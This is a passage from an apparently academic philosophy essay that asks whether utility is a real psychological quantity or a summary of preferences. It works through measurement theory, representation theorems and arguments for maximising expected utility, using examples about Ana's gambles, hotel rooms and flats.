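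Ana's stories show how much Sarin's assumption adds to independence. If a coin toss pays her €16 on heads and nothing on tails, raising the heads prize to €64 raises the toss's worth to her from €4 to €16. If tails pays €100, the same change raises it from €49 to €81. She welcomes the change in both cases, as independence requires. In the first story, where v = √x, the change raises the toss's value on v by 2 whatever tails pays. In the second, where v = x, it raises that value by 12 if tails pays nothing and by 32 if tails pays €100, which violates Sarin's assumption. Independence allows this because it concerns only the order of her preferences, whereas Sarin's assumption concerns their strength. Dyer and Sarin note that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's guarantee the assumption. Someone who thinks that u measures v has to defend it separately, and a person who cares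 about risk to v has an obvious reason to reject it.

### Is there a second quantity to measure?

Broome asks the same question about a person's good rather than her desires. He calls the claim that u measures good, apart from zero and unit, *Bernoulli's Hypothesis*, since Bernoulli seems to have assumed it. Broome finds it very implausible on its face. If the goodness of your day were the number of hours you spent thinking about philosophy, the hypothesis would make one hour for certain exactly as good for you as an even chance of two hours or none, but quite plausibly the certain hour is better.

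Broome (1992) nevertheless offers a way to justify the hypothesis, which is to show that one scale serves in several contexts where we weigh goods. We weigh what happens to a person in one possible state against what happens in another, and we weigh benefits to one person against benefits to another. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the same utilities serve for both. Under a similar principle about time, they would also serve for weighing good at one time in a life against good at another. If one scale serves in all three contexts, there is a case for saying that it measures how much good there is. The case is weaker for desire, because Ana's v describes how much she wants things, and it could be linear even if the best way to weigh her interests against Ben's used a square root.

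Greaves defends Harsanyi differently in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "well-being", as the early utilitarians used it, may never have been precise enough for Sen's question to have an answer. Someone storing cubic packages might ask whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which. If "well-being" is similarly imprecise, Harsanyi was free to make it precise by tying it to u, and he made no mistake about an independent quantity, because the word didn't refer to one.

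Greaves knows of only three attempts to define a scale of well-being without relying on gambles. If well-being is happiness and happiness comes in distinct steps, we could count them. If happiness turns out to depend on something physical, such as how fast certain neurons fire, we could use that as the scale. Or we could look for aspects of a life, such as health and housing, that contribute to well-being independently, so that their contributions add up. All three depend on assumptions that may be false.

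The economist John Weymark, who developed Sen's objection, is not persuaded that u has a privileged claim. Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out that expected utility theory contains more than a ranking, because it also covers how lotteries combine into other lotteries. Weymark concedes that he and Sen had overlooked this, but denies that the point gives a normatively compelling reason to treat utility as more than ordinal.

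Greaves's argument is strongest where people have no settled way of comparing improvements except by imagining gambles. In that case, there may be no fact about which of Ana's stories is true, and we lose nothing by using u as the measure of her desires. But if she always says that the step from €30 to €100 matters more to her than the step from €0 to €30, and this is consistent with her other comparisons, she has given "strength of desire" a meaning that doesn't depend on risk. Calling u the measure of her desires would then contradict what she says about them.

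## Does measurement theory show that utility is a real quantity?

Larroulet Philippi points out in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that nobody now doubts that temperature is a quantity, though medieval followers of Aristotle denied that heat was one. They argued that two warm bodies in contact do not make a greater heat, whereas two lengths together make a greater length. Doubts that utility is a quantity may be just as misplaced, and measurement theory gives the best reason for thinking so.

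### The case from length

To measure length, we compare rods, join them end to end, and choose numbers that match the results. The numbers are not inside the rods, just as there are no numbers inside Ana's head. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes set two tasks for any such procedure: to prove that suitable numbers exist if the comparisons obey certain laws, and to find out how far those numbers are unique. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did both for utility. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, became the standard statement of this approach, and it treats length and utility alike. *From Utility Measurement to the Representational Theory of Measurement* traces the approach to research that Suppes did on utility between 1953 and 1957.

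If length is real even though its numbers only represent comparisons, then utility could be real even though its numbers represent preferences. Elliott makes the general point with body weight in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*. Nobody has numbers attached to their body, but numbers can represent weights because numbers and weights share a structure.

We can't join two desires the way we can join two rods. Partly for this reason, a number of physicists and philosophers had concluded by the 1940s that psychologists had no basis for measuring anything. *Conjoint measurement* removed this obstacle by showing how to establish a quantity from rankings alone. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version of the theory in 1960, and Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another in 1964.

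### Nine hotel rooms

Suppose Ana ranks nine hotel rooms. Each is small, medium or large, and overlooks a car park, a garden or the sea. She prefers more space to less, the garden to the car park, and the sea to the garden. We want to know whether view and size each contribute a definite amount to a room's value for her, so that her ranking follows the sum f(view) + g(size).

These orders of views and sizes do not determine whether a small room overlooking the sea is better than a large one overlooking the car park. *Can Ordinal Utility Exist?* makes the same point about two restaurants, one cheaper and the other with better food. If Ana can rank such pairs, her ranking contains more information than the two separate orders.

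Her preference between two views must not depend on the size of the room, nor her preference between two sizes on the view. *Double cancellation* is a stricter test. Suppose that she prefers a small room with a garden view to a medium room over the car park, and a medium room with a sea view to a large room with a garden view. If the contributions add up, then

f(garden) + g(small) > f(car park) + g(medium), and

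f(sea) + g(medium) > f(garden) + g(large).

When we add these together, f(garden) and g(medium) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

f(sea) + g(small) > f(car park) + g(large).

So she must prefer the small room by the sea to the large room over the car park. In general, for any views a, b and c and any sizes x, y and z, if (b, x) ≽ (a, y) and (c, y) ≽ (b, z), then (c, x) ≽ (a, z).

An orderly ranking can fail this test. The table gives another guest's ranking of the rooms, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

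| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Garden | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sea | 5 | 8 | 9 |

He always prefers more space and a better view. He also has both preferences we supposed for Ana (3 beats 2, and 8 beats 7). But he ranks the small room by the sea below the large room over the car park, so we can't reproduce his ranking by adding a score for view to a score for size.

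To build a scale, we need more sizes. Suppose that for Ana, a garden view instead of the car park exactly makes up for having 16 square metres instead of 20, and also for having 20 instead of 26. The two increases in size must then be equally valuable, and we can use the change of view as a ruler to mark off further equal steps. *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* (Luce, 1996) explains how this replaces joining rods. We match a step in one factor to a step in the other, then match that second step to an adjacent step in the first factor. The trade-off method for measuring utility works in the same way, with the prizes for heads and tails as the two factors.

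Luce adds that the same mathematics covers physical attributes such as density, so utility would resemble established physical quantities in this respect. If Ana's rankings pass tests that many orderly rankings fail, they have a structure that needs explaining, and a real quantity in her mind would explain it.

### Which axioms can we test?

The scale also depends on assumptions that no test could refute, as Luce and Suppes show for length. We can test whether joining two rods in the opposite order gives the same length. But the *Archimedean* axiom is that enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will match or exceed any longer rod, and to refute it we would have to lay down infinitely many copies. *Solvability* requires that whenever one rod is longer than another, there is a third rod short enough that it and the shorter rod together are still shorter than the longer one. A box of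 five rods may contain no such third rod, although all five have lengths. Luce notes that solvability is the only axiom that need not hold for an additive scale to exist. It is a *structural* axiom, assumed so that there are enough objects for the proof.

The assumptions about utility are similarly mixed.

| Assumption | Could Ana's choices refute it? |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes, if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
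| Independence | Yes, if mixing two lotteries with a third reverses her preference |
| Completeness | Not if we force her to choose, because she will pick something even if she has no preference |
| Continuity | No, because we would have to try every probability |
| A rich stock of options | No, because it concerns which options exist |
| Preferences over acts nobody could perform | No, because nobody can offer her those acts |

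Even the first two tests are less decisive in practice, because people's choices vary from one occasion to the next.

The structural assumptions matter most for uniqueness. Suppose Ana always puts view before size. Her ranking of the nine rooms can be reproduced by scoring the car park view 0, the garden 3 and the sea 6, and the three sizes 0, 1 and 2. The ranking stays the same if the sea view scores 30 instead of 6. On the first scale, going from the garden to the sea is worth as much as going from the car park to the garden, but on the second it is worth nine times as much. Only her preferences about further options could distinguish the two scales, and a theorem that proves the scale is unique assumes that she has those preferences.

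Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, reports that Ran Spiegler, Andrew Caplin and others have objected to identifying preferences with choices because many economic models involve preferences between situations that the agent cannot choose. A realist can more easily accept such preferences as judgements, but must then admit that the evidence for them doesn't come from choices.

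Satisfying the axioms also doesn't establish which quantity we have measured. Ana's ranking of simple tickets also passes double cancellation, with the prize x and the chance of winning p as the two factors. But as we saw, square-root utilities with averaging and linear utilities with squared weights both produce that ranking. Other gambles can separate the two accounts.

### Are some attributes not quantities at all?

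The psychologist Joel Michell has criticised his colleagues for presuming that the attributes they study are quantitative instead of testing whether they are. People experienced temperature as a matter of degree before anyone showed it to be a quantity, but he denies that everything that comes in degrees must turn out to be a quantity. Utility theorists meet his demand better than most, because independence and double cancellation are real tests. But almost nobody in the surveys that Echenique and colleagues analysed fitted expected utility exactly, so a defender has to attribute the departures to error or change the theory.

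A more radical complaint is that better tests would not help, because the levels of some human attributes are ordered but have no distances between them. The psychologist Edwin Boring called this the *quantity objection* in 1921, when discussing critics of Gustav Fechner, who had tried to measure the intensity of sensations. One critic, Johannes von Kries, could make no sense of the claim that one pain is exactly ten times as strong as another. Larroulet Philippi notes that Mill had made a related criticism of Bentham, for assuming that pleasures and pains are all of one kind.

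Michell's example is how independently elderly people can live. Someone who can do everything her neighbour can, and can also climb stairs, is the more independent of the two. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, so Michell argues that neither is larger than the other. We could say something similar about Ana, whose first €36 might keep her from going hungry and whose next €64 might pay for a concert.

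Larroulet Philippi replies that if independence were just a collection of abilities, it wouldn't even have an order. Two people who lost their abilities in different sequences could each do something the other couldn't, and neither would be more independent. Researchers can instead treat the attribute as a theoretical quantity that helps cause what they observe, as physicists did with temperature.

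The objection seems even weaker against u, the utility we infer from gambles. To compare the two steps in u, we only need Ana to find €36 exactly as good as a 60% chance of €100, and she can do that without thinking that food and music are alike. The objection is stronger against v, the strength of her desire. If she cannot say whether the meal or the concert would be the greater improvement, there may be no distances for v to measure.

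Larroulet Philippi also warns that researchers who postulate a quantity must specify it precisely enough that they could turn out to be wrong, as Charles Richter did for earthquakes in 1935. Earlier scales had combined effects as different as public panic and fallen plaster. Richter supposed that the largest movement recorded by a certain kind of seismometer, corrected for distance and other factors, reflected a single quantity, magnitude. If he was right, instruments in different places should assign the same magnitude to the same earthquake. Later work revealed problems with his scale and led to better ones.

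The experiments that compared ways of measuring utility, such as certainty equivalents and trade-offs, were tests of this kind. After corrections, several methods agreed for the students in Cachan, but five methods for health states did not. This is stronger evidence than researchers have for most human attributes, but much weaker than seismologists have.

### Three accounts of measurement

What such agreement would prove depends on what measurement is. *Foundations of Measurement* defines it as a mapping from a structure we observe to a structure of numbers. By this definition, we have measured Ana's utility once we have a function that reproduces her preferences, whatever goes on in her mind. A constructivist can therefore accept every theorem in the book and still deny that utility is a real quantity.

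Critics of the mapping account object that it ignores error and the construction of reliable instruments. Heilmann, in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, avoids this objection by treating the theorems as a library of results about which relations numbers can represent, whether or not anyone can observe those relations. Researchers can use the theorems to form precise concepts before they measure anything. On this reading, Savage's use of impossible acts is not a problem. But his theorem then only clarifies what it would be to have a utility function, and we still need an account of how to find out what Ana's utility function is.

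On the philosopher Eran Tal's account, as Larroulet Philippi describes it, measuring is a modelling task that relies on theoretical and statistical assumptions, and the claim that an attribute is quantitative is a working hypothesis. The hypothesis gains support if it makes the data cohere with theory and with what we know about the measuring process. When loss aversion inflates Ana's probability equivalent for €36, her answer is like the reading of a thermometer left in the sun. Once we correct it with a model of loss aversion, it matches her other answers. Such matches support realism about utility only together with the model, since the same answers would give different utilities if we replaced averaging with another decision rule.

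Borsboom and colleagues' latent-variable account is stricter, because it requires an attribute to exist and to cause the differences in people's responses, as a rise in temperature makes mercury expand. On this account, we have measured Ana's utility only if it helps cause her to choose the €40. A constructivist would have to say that nobody has ever measured utility in this sense, since a summary of choices cannot cause those choices. But the account does not independently prove realism, because anyone who applies it to utility has already assumed that there is a cause to measure.

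A statistical model that fits the data does not prove the assumption either. The snack buyer's choices, for example, fitted two different accounts of his utilities equally well. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) makes the broader criticism that psychologists rely on statistical modelling and neglect well-founded measurement processes.

### Do economists need minds?

Economists have had a similar debate since Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published "The case for mindless economics" in 2008. They argued that to prefer one option to another is simply to be disposed to choose it, and that two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.

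Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived, and economists could likewise draw conclusions about minds even if choices were their only evidence. In an example they borrow from Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or seeking the host's approval, and these explanations could predict the same choices of apples. One of them may still be correct, and we could look for evidence by asking the guest or observing other situations.

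They also give a positive argument for *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions are committed to preferences and beliefs, in the sense that every acceptable model of those theories contains something that plays their role.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories are committed to is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Physicists' best theory was committed to the Higgs boson before anyone had detected it.
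3. Economics is a normal science.

So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, rejects both this conclusion and Gul and Pesendorfer's behaviourism. Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1948 that people choose *as if* they calculated expected utilities, whether or not they do. Moscati doubts behavioural economists' frequent claim to have improved on this by describing how people really think, because the formula of prospect theory is even harder to calculate than expected utility, and introspection reveals no such calculation. Some psychologists propose simple rules of thumb instead, but Moscati argues that these too require more arithmetic than people seem to do. All such models may still be useful for explaining and predicting choices, even if their mechanisms are fictions.

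The difficulty of the arithmetic is not a strong reason to doubt that utility is real. A cyclist can keep her balance without solving equations, and Ana might weigh her desires against the risks without multiplying anything. Moscati answers that the only evidence for unconscious processes is indirect and comes from how well they account for choices. But scientists accept many things as real on indirect evidence. Dietrich and List point out, for example, that we see only the traces of electrons.

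Moscati's better argument is that decision theorists have no single best theory. One rival is the *priority heuristic*, which says that people take a gamble if its expected payout is at least twice the other's. Otherwise they first compare the worst outcomes, and if these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, they choose the gamble with the better one. Suppose Ana chooses between €40 and her 60% ticket. The ticket's expected payout of €60 is less than twice €40, so she compares the worst outcomes, €40 and nothing, which differ by more than a tenth of the largest prize. The heuristic therefore predicts that she takes the €40, as her square-root utilities do, but it doesn't use utilities. If we accepted the commitments of both theories, we would have to believe that her mind works in two incompatible ways.

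This gives us a reason to suspend judgement, but not to conclude that utilities are fictions. Given a choice between €33 and the ticket, for example, the heuristic selects the €33, while someone with Ana's utilities takes the ticket. Experiments can therefore favour one theory over the other. Moscati also limits the argument to the current state of decision theory.

Dietrich and List's argument faces a further problem when applied to utility. As Moscati notes, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of the theory, preferences alone explain choices, and the utility function merely represents those preferences. Every model that satisfies the axioms contains a utility function, but it also contains the square of that function, and it would be strange to conclude that both are mental states. The argument might establish that Ana has real preferences, but to establish that there is a real quantity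 behind them, we would need evidence for a theory like Bernoulli's, in which utilities help to produce preferences.

Even that would not show that Ana ought to maximise the quantity's expected value. Measurement theory shows that a utility scale exists if her preferences obey the axioms, but not that they ought to obey them. The hotel guest whose preferences violated double cancellation made no mistake. Perhaps he minds the car park less in a large room, where he can sit away from the window. We just can't represent his preferences by adding a score for the view to a score for the size. To call Ana irrational for violating independence, we would need a reason why the possible outcomes of a gamble, unlike the features of a room, must contribute separately to its value.

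## If utility is only a summary of preferences, what is left of the norm?

Someone who has no idea what her utilities are can still notice that she prefers one flat to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Buchak points out that this lets people follow the rule "maximise the expectation of your own utility function" even when they don't know what that function is. Because of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a person can check her preferences against the axioms without calculating a utility.

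This replaces the *maximisation norm*, which requires Ana to maximise expected utility, with the *axiom norm*, which requires her preferences to obey the axioms. Whether the two norms are equivalent depends on whose utility function the maximisation norm refers to.

### Your own utility function, or any at all

On the wide reading, which requires only that Ana maximise the expectation of some utility function, the maximisation norm is equivalent to the axiom norm. If Ana's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees that there is a utility function whose expectation she maximises. Conversely, if her preferences follow the expectation of some function, they must satisfy the axioms. Independence, for example, holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but never reverses it.

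The narrow reading, which concerns the utility function Ana actually has, is not equivalent to the axiom norm. Suppose Ana's desire for money follows the square-root curve, but she ranks all gambles by their average payout. She therefore prefers the 60% ticket for €100 to a sure €40. Her preferences obey every axiom, because they maximise the expectation of the function x/100. But the sure €40 has slightly higher expected utility on the square-root curve, so she does not maximise the expectation of her actual utility function.

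This is a problem for a realist who wants to rely on the theorem. As Buchak notes, maximising the expectation of *some* utility function doesn't guarantee that you maximise the expectation of your own. The realist needs a further principle that connects the utility function in the theorem to the utilities in Ana's mind.

A constructivist doesn't have this problem, because on that view the case is impossible. If Ana ranks gambles by their average payout, then x/100 *is* her utility function. But she also cannot break the narrow norm, because any preferences that have a utility function maximise its expectation. Buchak concludes that the axiom norm is the only sensible version for anyone who thinks utility refers to nothing real.

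### From "can be represented as" to "is"

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems cannot justify the maximisation norm on either view. The justification they have in mind goes like this:

1. Our preferences ought to obey the axioms.
2. If they do, we can be represented as maximising expected utility.
3. So we ought to maximise expected utility.

The conclusion that we ought to maximise expected utility doesn't follow, because the premises show at most that we ought to be *representable* as maximising it, which is a weaker requirement. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of Jones, who has a glass of single malt whisky. Drinking it has the highest expected utility for him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. If all his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, his choice is consistent with the premises.

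They make the same point about a change over time with the case of Sherlock Holmes, who wakes from a blow to the head with Moriarty's credences and utilities but his own old preferences. He obeys the axioms as well as before, but he no longer maximises his expected utility.

The argument is valid only if we add a premise that Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, calls *Representation Accuracy*. According to this premise, if an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique utility function and a unique set of probabilities, then these are her actual utilities and credences. Given this premise, Jones and Holmes are impossible, and anyone who obeys the axioms maximises her own expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg's main argument is a dilemma about what sort of claim this premise is.

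### If the premise is an empirical claim

Suppose first that Representation Accuracy is a claim about human psychology. It concerns people whose preferences obey the axioms, and the surveys that Echenique and colleagues analysed contained hardly any such people. Meacham and Weisberg give an everyday example of how we fail to obey them. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

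If we count every impulse and bias as part of what people want, utility becomes whatever is left of preference once we have taken out belief, and it is no longer interesting that people maximise it. We could then say, for example, that these shoppers maximise expected utility because they get special satisfaction from a proportionally large bargain.

So we know very little about the minds of people who obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg say that such people might combine their credences and utilities by a rule other than averaging, or might have no numerical credences or utilities at all. Their utilities might also depend on the state of the world, like those of the ice-cream seller. Meacham and Weisberg suggest that claiming to know which of these is true is like claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, a claim nobody has evidence for or against.

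They may be slightly too pessimistic. After researchers corrected for probability weighting, the Cachan students' gambles roughly matched their direct comparisons, so people who didn't weight probabilities might show the same match without correction. This extrapolates from group averages, but it is some evidence.

Christensen has a deeper objection, which would apply even if psychologists confirmed that people with orderly preferences always maximise expected utility. We might discover that, given how human minds work, only people with paranoid delusions have preferences orderly enough to obey the axioms. That wouldn't make it rational to have delusions. Likewise, the link between orderly preferences and maximising would be a fact about human psychology, and wouldn't show that rationality requires maximising.

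### If the premise is a definition

The alternative is to make Representation Accuracy true by definition, so that "utility" just means the function the theorem supplies. Meacham and Weisberg call this *utility\** to distinguish it from utility in the ordinary sense of how much someone wants something.

Nobody can break a norm to maximise expected utility\*. People who violate the axioms have no utilities\*, so the norm doesn't apply to them, and people who obey the axioms comply automatically. It is like requiring bachelors to be unmarried. A constructivist also can't easily claim that utility\* is a more precise replacement for the ordinary notion, as temperature in physics was for warmth. A good replacement should apply to most of the same cases as the original, and most people have desires but no utilities\*.

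A functionalist might hope to avoid both parts of the dilemma. On this view, producing preferences is part of what makes something a utility, so the link between utility and preference is neither a regularity that psychologists have yet to confirm nor an arbitrary definition. Christensen considers a similar view about credence, and replies that credences have many effects besides producing preferences. An athlete who has little confidence of winning may perform badly. A man who becomes more confident that there is a stranger in his house becomes more afraid. Patients who are confident that a medicine works often improve even if it is a placebo. If all these effects help to determine what someone's credences are, the interpretation that fits the effects best overall may not be the one on which she maximises expected utility.

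The same reasoning seems to apply to desire. How much Ana wants €100 shows in how hard she would work for it, how disappointed she would be to lose it, and which gambles she prefers. A functionalist who counts all of this has a notion of utility worth caring about, but can't guarantee that it matches the function in the theorem. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the related claim that someone who knew all the physical facts about an agent could work out what she believes and desires.

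### Christensen's substitute

Christensen rejects Representation Accuracy and replaces it with a norm, *Informed Preference*. Under this norm, an ideally rational agent would rather stake a desirable prize on B than on A if and only if she thinks B is more probable. People can violate the norm, and are irrational if they do. Christensen then argues that preferences ought to obey the axioms, that credences ought to match preferences in this way, and that only probabilistic credences can meet both requirements.

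Meacham and Weisberg reply that other credences can meet them too, because Informed Preference concerns only which of two events the agent thinks more probable. For example, replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into roughly −0.67, 0 and 2. These numbers are not probabilities, but they are in the same order, so an agent who had them as credences would still stake prizes on the right events. The reply assumes that such numbers could describe a different state of mind and not just the same one on another scale, which Zynda and Elliott question, as we have seen.

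Christensen's argument is about credence, and it is harder to find a substitute of this kind for utility. It would be too weak to require only that if Ana wants one outcome more than another, she should prefer it, and should prefer a higher chance of it to a lower one. If she wants every euro equally but is cautious about risk, she meets this requirement, since she always prefers more money and better chances of it, yet she doesn't maximise the expected satisfaction of her desires. To fault her, we would have to require her preferences to follow the probability-weighted average of her desires, which is the narrow norm itself. Christensen refuses to assume anything so strong about credence and preference, because it would beg the question and make the theorem unnecessary.

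### What a constructivist can say

The obvious reply to the charge of triviality is that people do break the axiom norm. Ana did when she chose the ticket over €40 after treating it as worth only €36. A constructivist can say that the axiom norm is the real norm, and that "maximise expected utility" is a convenient way of stating it.

Meacham and Weisberg consider two versions of this reply. In one, the norm requires an agent to *have* utilities\* and credences of the same kind. They object that this changes the subject, because decision theory was supposed to guide an agent's choice among her options, and every option maximises expected utility on some assignment of probabilities and utilities. They are right about individual options. Even if Ana preferred a 20% chance of €100 to an 80% chance, we could fit that preference with a function that gives €0 more utility than €100. But Ana has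 many preferences, and most combinations of them fit no utility function. The norm therefore restricts combinations of preferences, though it never forbids a single one.

In the other version, Ana ought to act *as if* she were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this only requires her to obey the axioms, which was the argument's starting assumption, so the theorem has justified nothing. It also no longer matters that the theorem supplies a unique utility function, since one that fits her preferences is enough.

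This is a large concession for a constructivist, since the theorem then gives Ana no new reason to be consistent. The theorem still helps her work out what consistency involves, as when we used her earlier answers to predict what a new coin toss should be worth to her. But whether she ought to care about the result depends entirely on the arguments for the axioms.

Okasha goes further in the constructivist's favour, arguing that the mentalistic interpretation of decision theory is preferable for describing people, but that normative decision theory cannot dispense with the behaviouristic one. The cases of Jones and Holmes give his view some support. If utilities are real, the theorem allows someone to obey the axioms without maximising their own expected utility, which is impossible if utilities merely represent preferences. However, the behaviouristic interpretation makes the norm easier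 to derive by making it less demanding, and it doesn't answer someone who thinks Jones has made a mistake in pouring away the whisky.

### Preferences without minds

The constructivist's norm has even less content if preferences, too, are only patterns in what people do. Thoma defends this view of preferences even for those who want to explain actions by everyday beliefs and desires. In her example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available on both days. The natural explanation is that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. In a decision-theoretic model, though, "drinks coffee" can't be both better and worse than "drinks tea", so the outcomes have to include the meeting, the caffeine, whether she is late, and anything else that might affect her choice.

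Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to outcomes as detailed as these. A sleepy person who makes coffee because she likes it may never have thought about having coffee on a day with no meeting and plenty of time, yet she still acts intentionally and sensibly. Citing a preference for the detailed outcome wouldn't explain much either. If a child says he swapped one trading card for another "because I preferred it", we still want to know what he liked about the card. For Thoma, the model is meant to reveal patterns in choices from which we can infer simpler desires, and it can do this whether or not anyone has the detailed preferences. The same applies to utilities, because they attach to the same detailed outcomes.

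This partly answers the complaint that utilities\* have nothing to do with what people want, since a summary of someone's choices can be good evidence of her desires. But the argument is about explanation and gives nobody a reason to make her choices consistent. It also creates a problem for anyone who uses the behavioural reading as a norm. Suppose someone switches between coffee and tea for no reason. We could still count her choices as consistent by describing the outcomes as "coffee on Monday" and "tea on Tuesday". If we may always do this, nobody can break the axioms, and the charge of triviality returns.

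To prevent this, we need to say which differences between outcomes count. The natural answer is that the day of the week counts only if she cares about it, but this appeals to her attitudes, not just her choices. Constructivists who regard preferences as judgements can give that answer, because they deny only that utilities are real. It is much less clear that someone who equates preference with choice can.

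Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects equating preference with choice. He replies to Thoma and other critics that preferences are and should be an agent's overall comparisons of her options, and calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". Thoma doesn't equate them for normative purposes either. A separate article on normative decision theory (Thoma 2021) proposes that preference tracks how desirable an option is in the light of all the agent's relevant attitudes. On this view, Jones's preference for pouring away the whisky could be mistaken even if it fits with all his others, because it could fail to track how desirable that option is. But then the norm no longer rests on preferences alone.

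### Which preference should change?

Suppose Ana is choosing between three flats. The large one has 60 square metres and costs €1,000 a month, the medium one has 50 and costs €950, and the small one has 40 and costs €900. A €50 difference in monthly rent hardly matters to her, so she prefers the large flat to the medium one and the medium one to the small one. But a €100 difference seems large to her, so she prefers the small flat to the large one.

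No utility function fits these preferences, because the large flat would need a higher utility than the medium one, the medium one a higher utility than the small one, and the small one a higher utility than the large one. Her preferences therefore violate the axiom norm, but the norm doesn't determine which flat she should rent. With three pairs of flats, there are eight possible patterns of strict preference. Two are cycles, and the other six are rankings of the three flats, all of which satisfy the norm. Each flat comes first in two of these rankings. Even if she reverses only one preference, she can satisfy the norm by reversing any of the three, and each reversal puts a different flat first.

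Her other preferences might help, but the axioms don't require her to follow them. Suppose that, in her choices among twenty other flats, she has consistently treated an extra 10 square metres as worth €80 a month. By that standard the large flat is better, since its 20 extra square metres are worth €160 and cost only €100. Her preference for the small flat then seems to be the exception. But she would be just as consistent if she kept that preference, decided that she had been overpaying for space, and revised her view of the other twenty.

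A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reports a related argument. If utility merely measures preference, and choices reveal preference, decision theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but cannot restrict what she chooses in novel situations. This is most convincing when the outcomes themselves are new. If Ana has never considered living abroad, her preferences about flats and money don't settle how she should rank it. The argument is less convincing for a new gamble over familiar prizes, because her existing preferences imply how much it should be worth to her, though she can always revise them instead of accepting the result.

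The norm is therefore more useful for assessing people than for guiding them. Buchak distinguishes these two uses of decision theory. An observer can tell from the cycle that something is wrong with Ana's preferences without knowing what she wants. Ana already suspects this, but she needs to know what to do about it.

Logic has the same limitation. Suppose Ana's train is on time, and she believes that it leaves at nine, that it is now half past nine, and that it can't have left yet. These beliefs are inconsistent, but she has to check a clock or the timetable to find out which to give up. Buchak, who compares the axioms to logic in this way, mentions the philosopher Niko Kolodny's proposal that inconsistent beliefs are a sign that at least one of them is not the belief that reason requires. Applied to preferences, this would mean that the cycle is a sign of Ana's mistake, which is to have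 a preference that her reasons don't support.

To find that mistake, she has to ask whether 20 square metres matter more to her than €100 a month. A constructivist can allow this question, because one can deny that utilities are real without denying that she has reasons for her preferences. But she has to base her answer on what she cares about in a flat, and the utility function can only record it once she has decided.

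## If utility is a real quantity, why maximise its expectation?

For a realist, how much Ana wants each sum of money is a fact about her, and her choices can serve her desires well or badly. The maximisation norm therefore has real content, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't prove it. Suppose we know that Ana wants every euro equally, so that her strength of desire for a sum x is v = x/100, and that she prefers €30 to a coin toss for €100. As we saw, such preferences can obey every axiom without maximising expected v. Realism alone doesn't explain why she should maximise it, and Allais, who was a realist about utility, rejected the rule.

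### A hundred coin tosses

One answer is that maximising expected utility does well on average over time. Buchak describes this as a central early justification of the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such arguments fell somewhat out of favour as realism about utility declined. A realist therefore has some reason to return to them.

Suppose Ana faces the same choice 100 times. If she always takes the €30, she gets €3,000. If she always takes the toss, she can expect about 50 heads and €5,000. Her chance of getting fewer than 30 heads, and so less than €3,000, is about 1 in 62,000. More generally, by the laws of large numbers, the average result of independent gambles becomes very likely to be close to the expected value as the number of gambles grows.

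The argument adds up v across the tosses, which is harmless if she values every euro equally. But suppose v is the square root of her total winnings. Then she should take €30 over a single toss, as we calculated earlier, but choose a hundred tosses over €3,000, because √5,000 is much greater than √3,000. So even someone who maximises expected utility can't always decide about one gamble by asking how a long series of them would turn out.

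Easwaran (2014) raises two further objections in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. First, a good series of choices can contain bad ones, just as a good rule can sometimes require a bad act. Second, no finite series makes the result certain. A hundred tosses could all land tails and leave Ana with nothing, whereas a hundred sums of €30 guarantee her €3,000. We already need a principle for weighing risks before we can conclude that she should accept this tiny one.

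That principle can't be to choose whatever will very probably turn out better, because it would then recommend taking a gamble with a 99.9% chance of winning €1 and a 0.1% chance of losing €10,000, which loses about €9 on average. We could also take into account the size of the possible losses, but Easwaran thinks this comes close to assuming the expected utility rule.

A cautious person can accept the long-run argument for a hundred tosses and reject its conclusion for one. Suppose Ana squares probabilities, as in the rank-dependent account. She values a single toss at €25 and takes the €30 instead. But if someone offers her all hundred tosses as a package, she values them at about €4,720, because the total is unlikely to be far from €5,000. So the long run gives her a reason to value gambles close to their average when she faces many small, independent ones that she can treat as a package,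 but much less reason when she chooses a career or decides whether to have a dangerous operation.

### From dominance to the average

Easwaran offers a different argument, which applies to single choices and doesn't use a representation theorem. It starts from Ana's credences and from how much better some outcomes are than others, and works out which preferences she ought to have:

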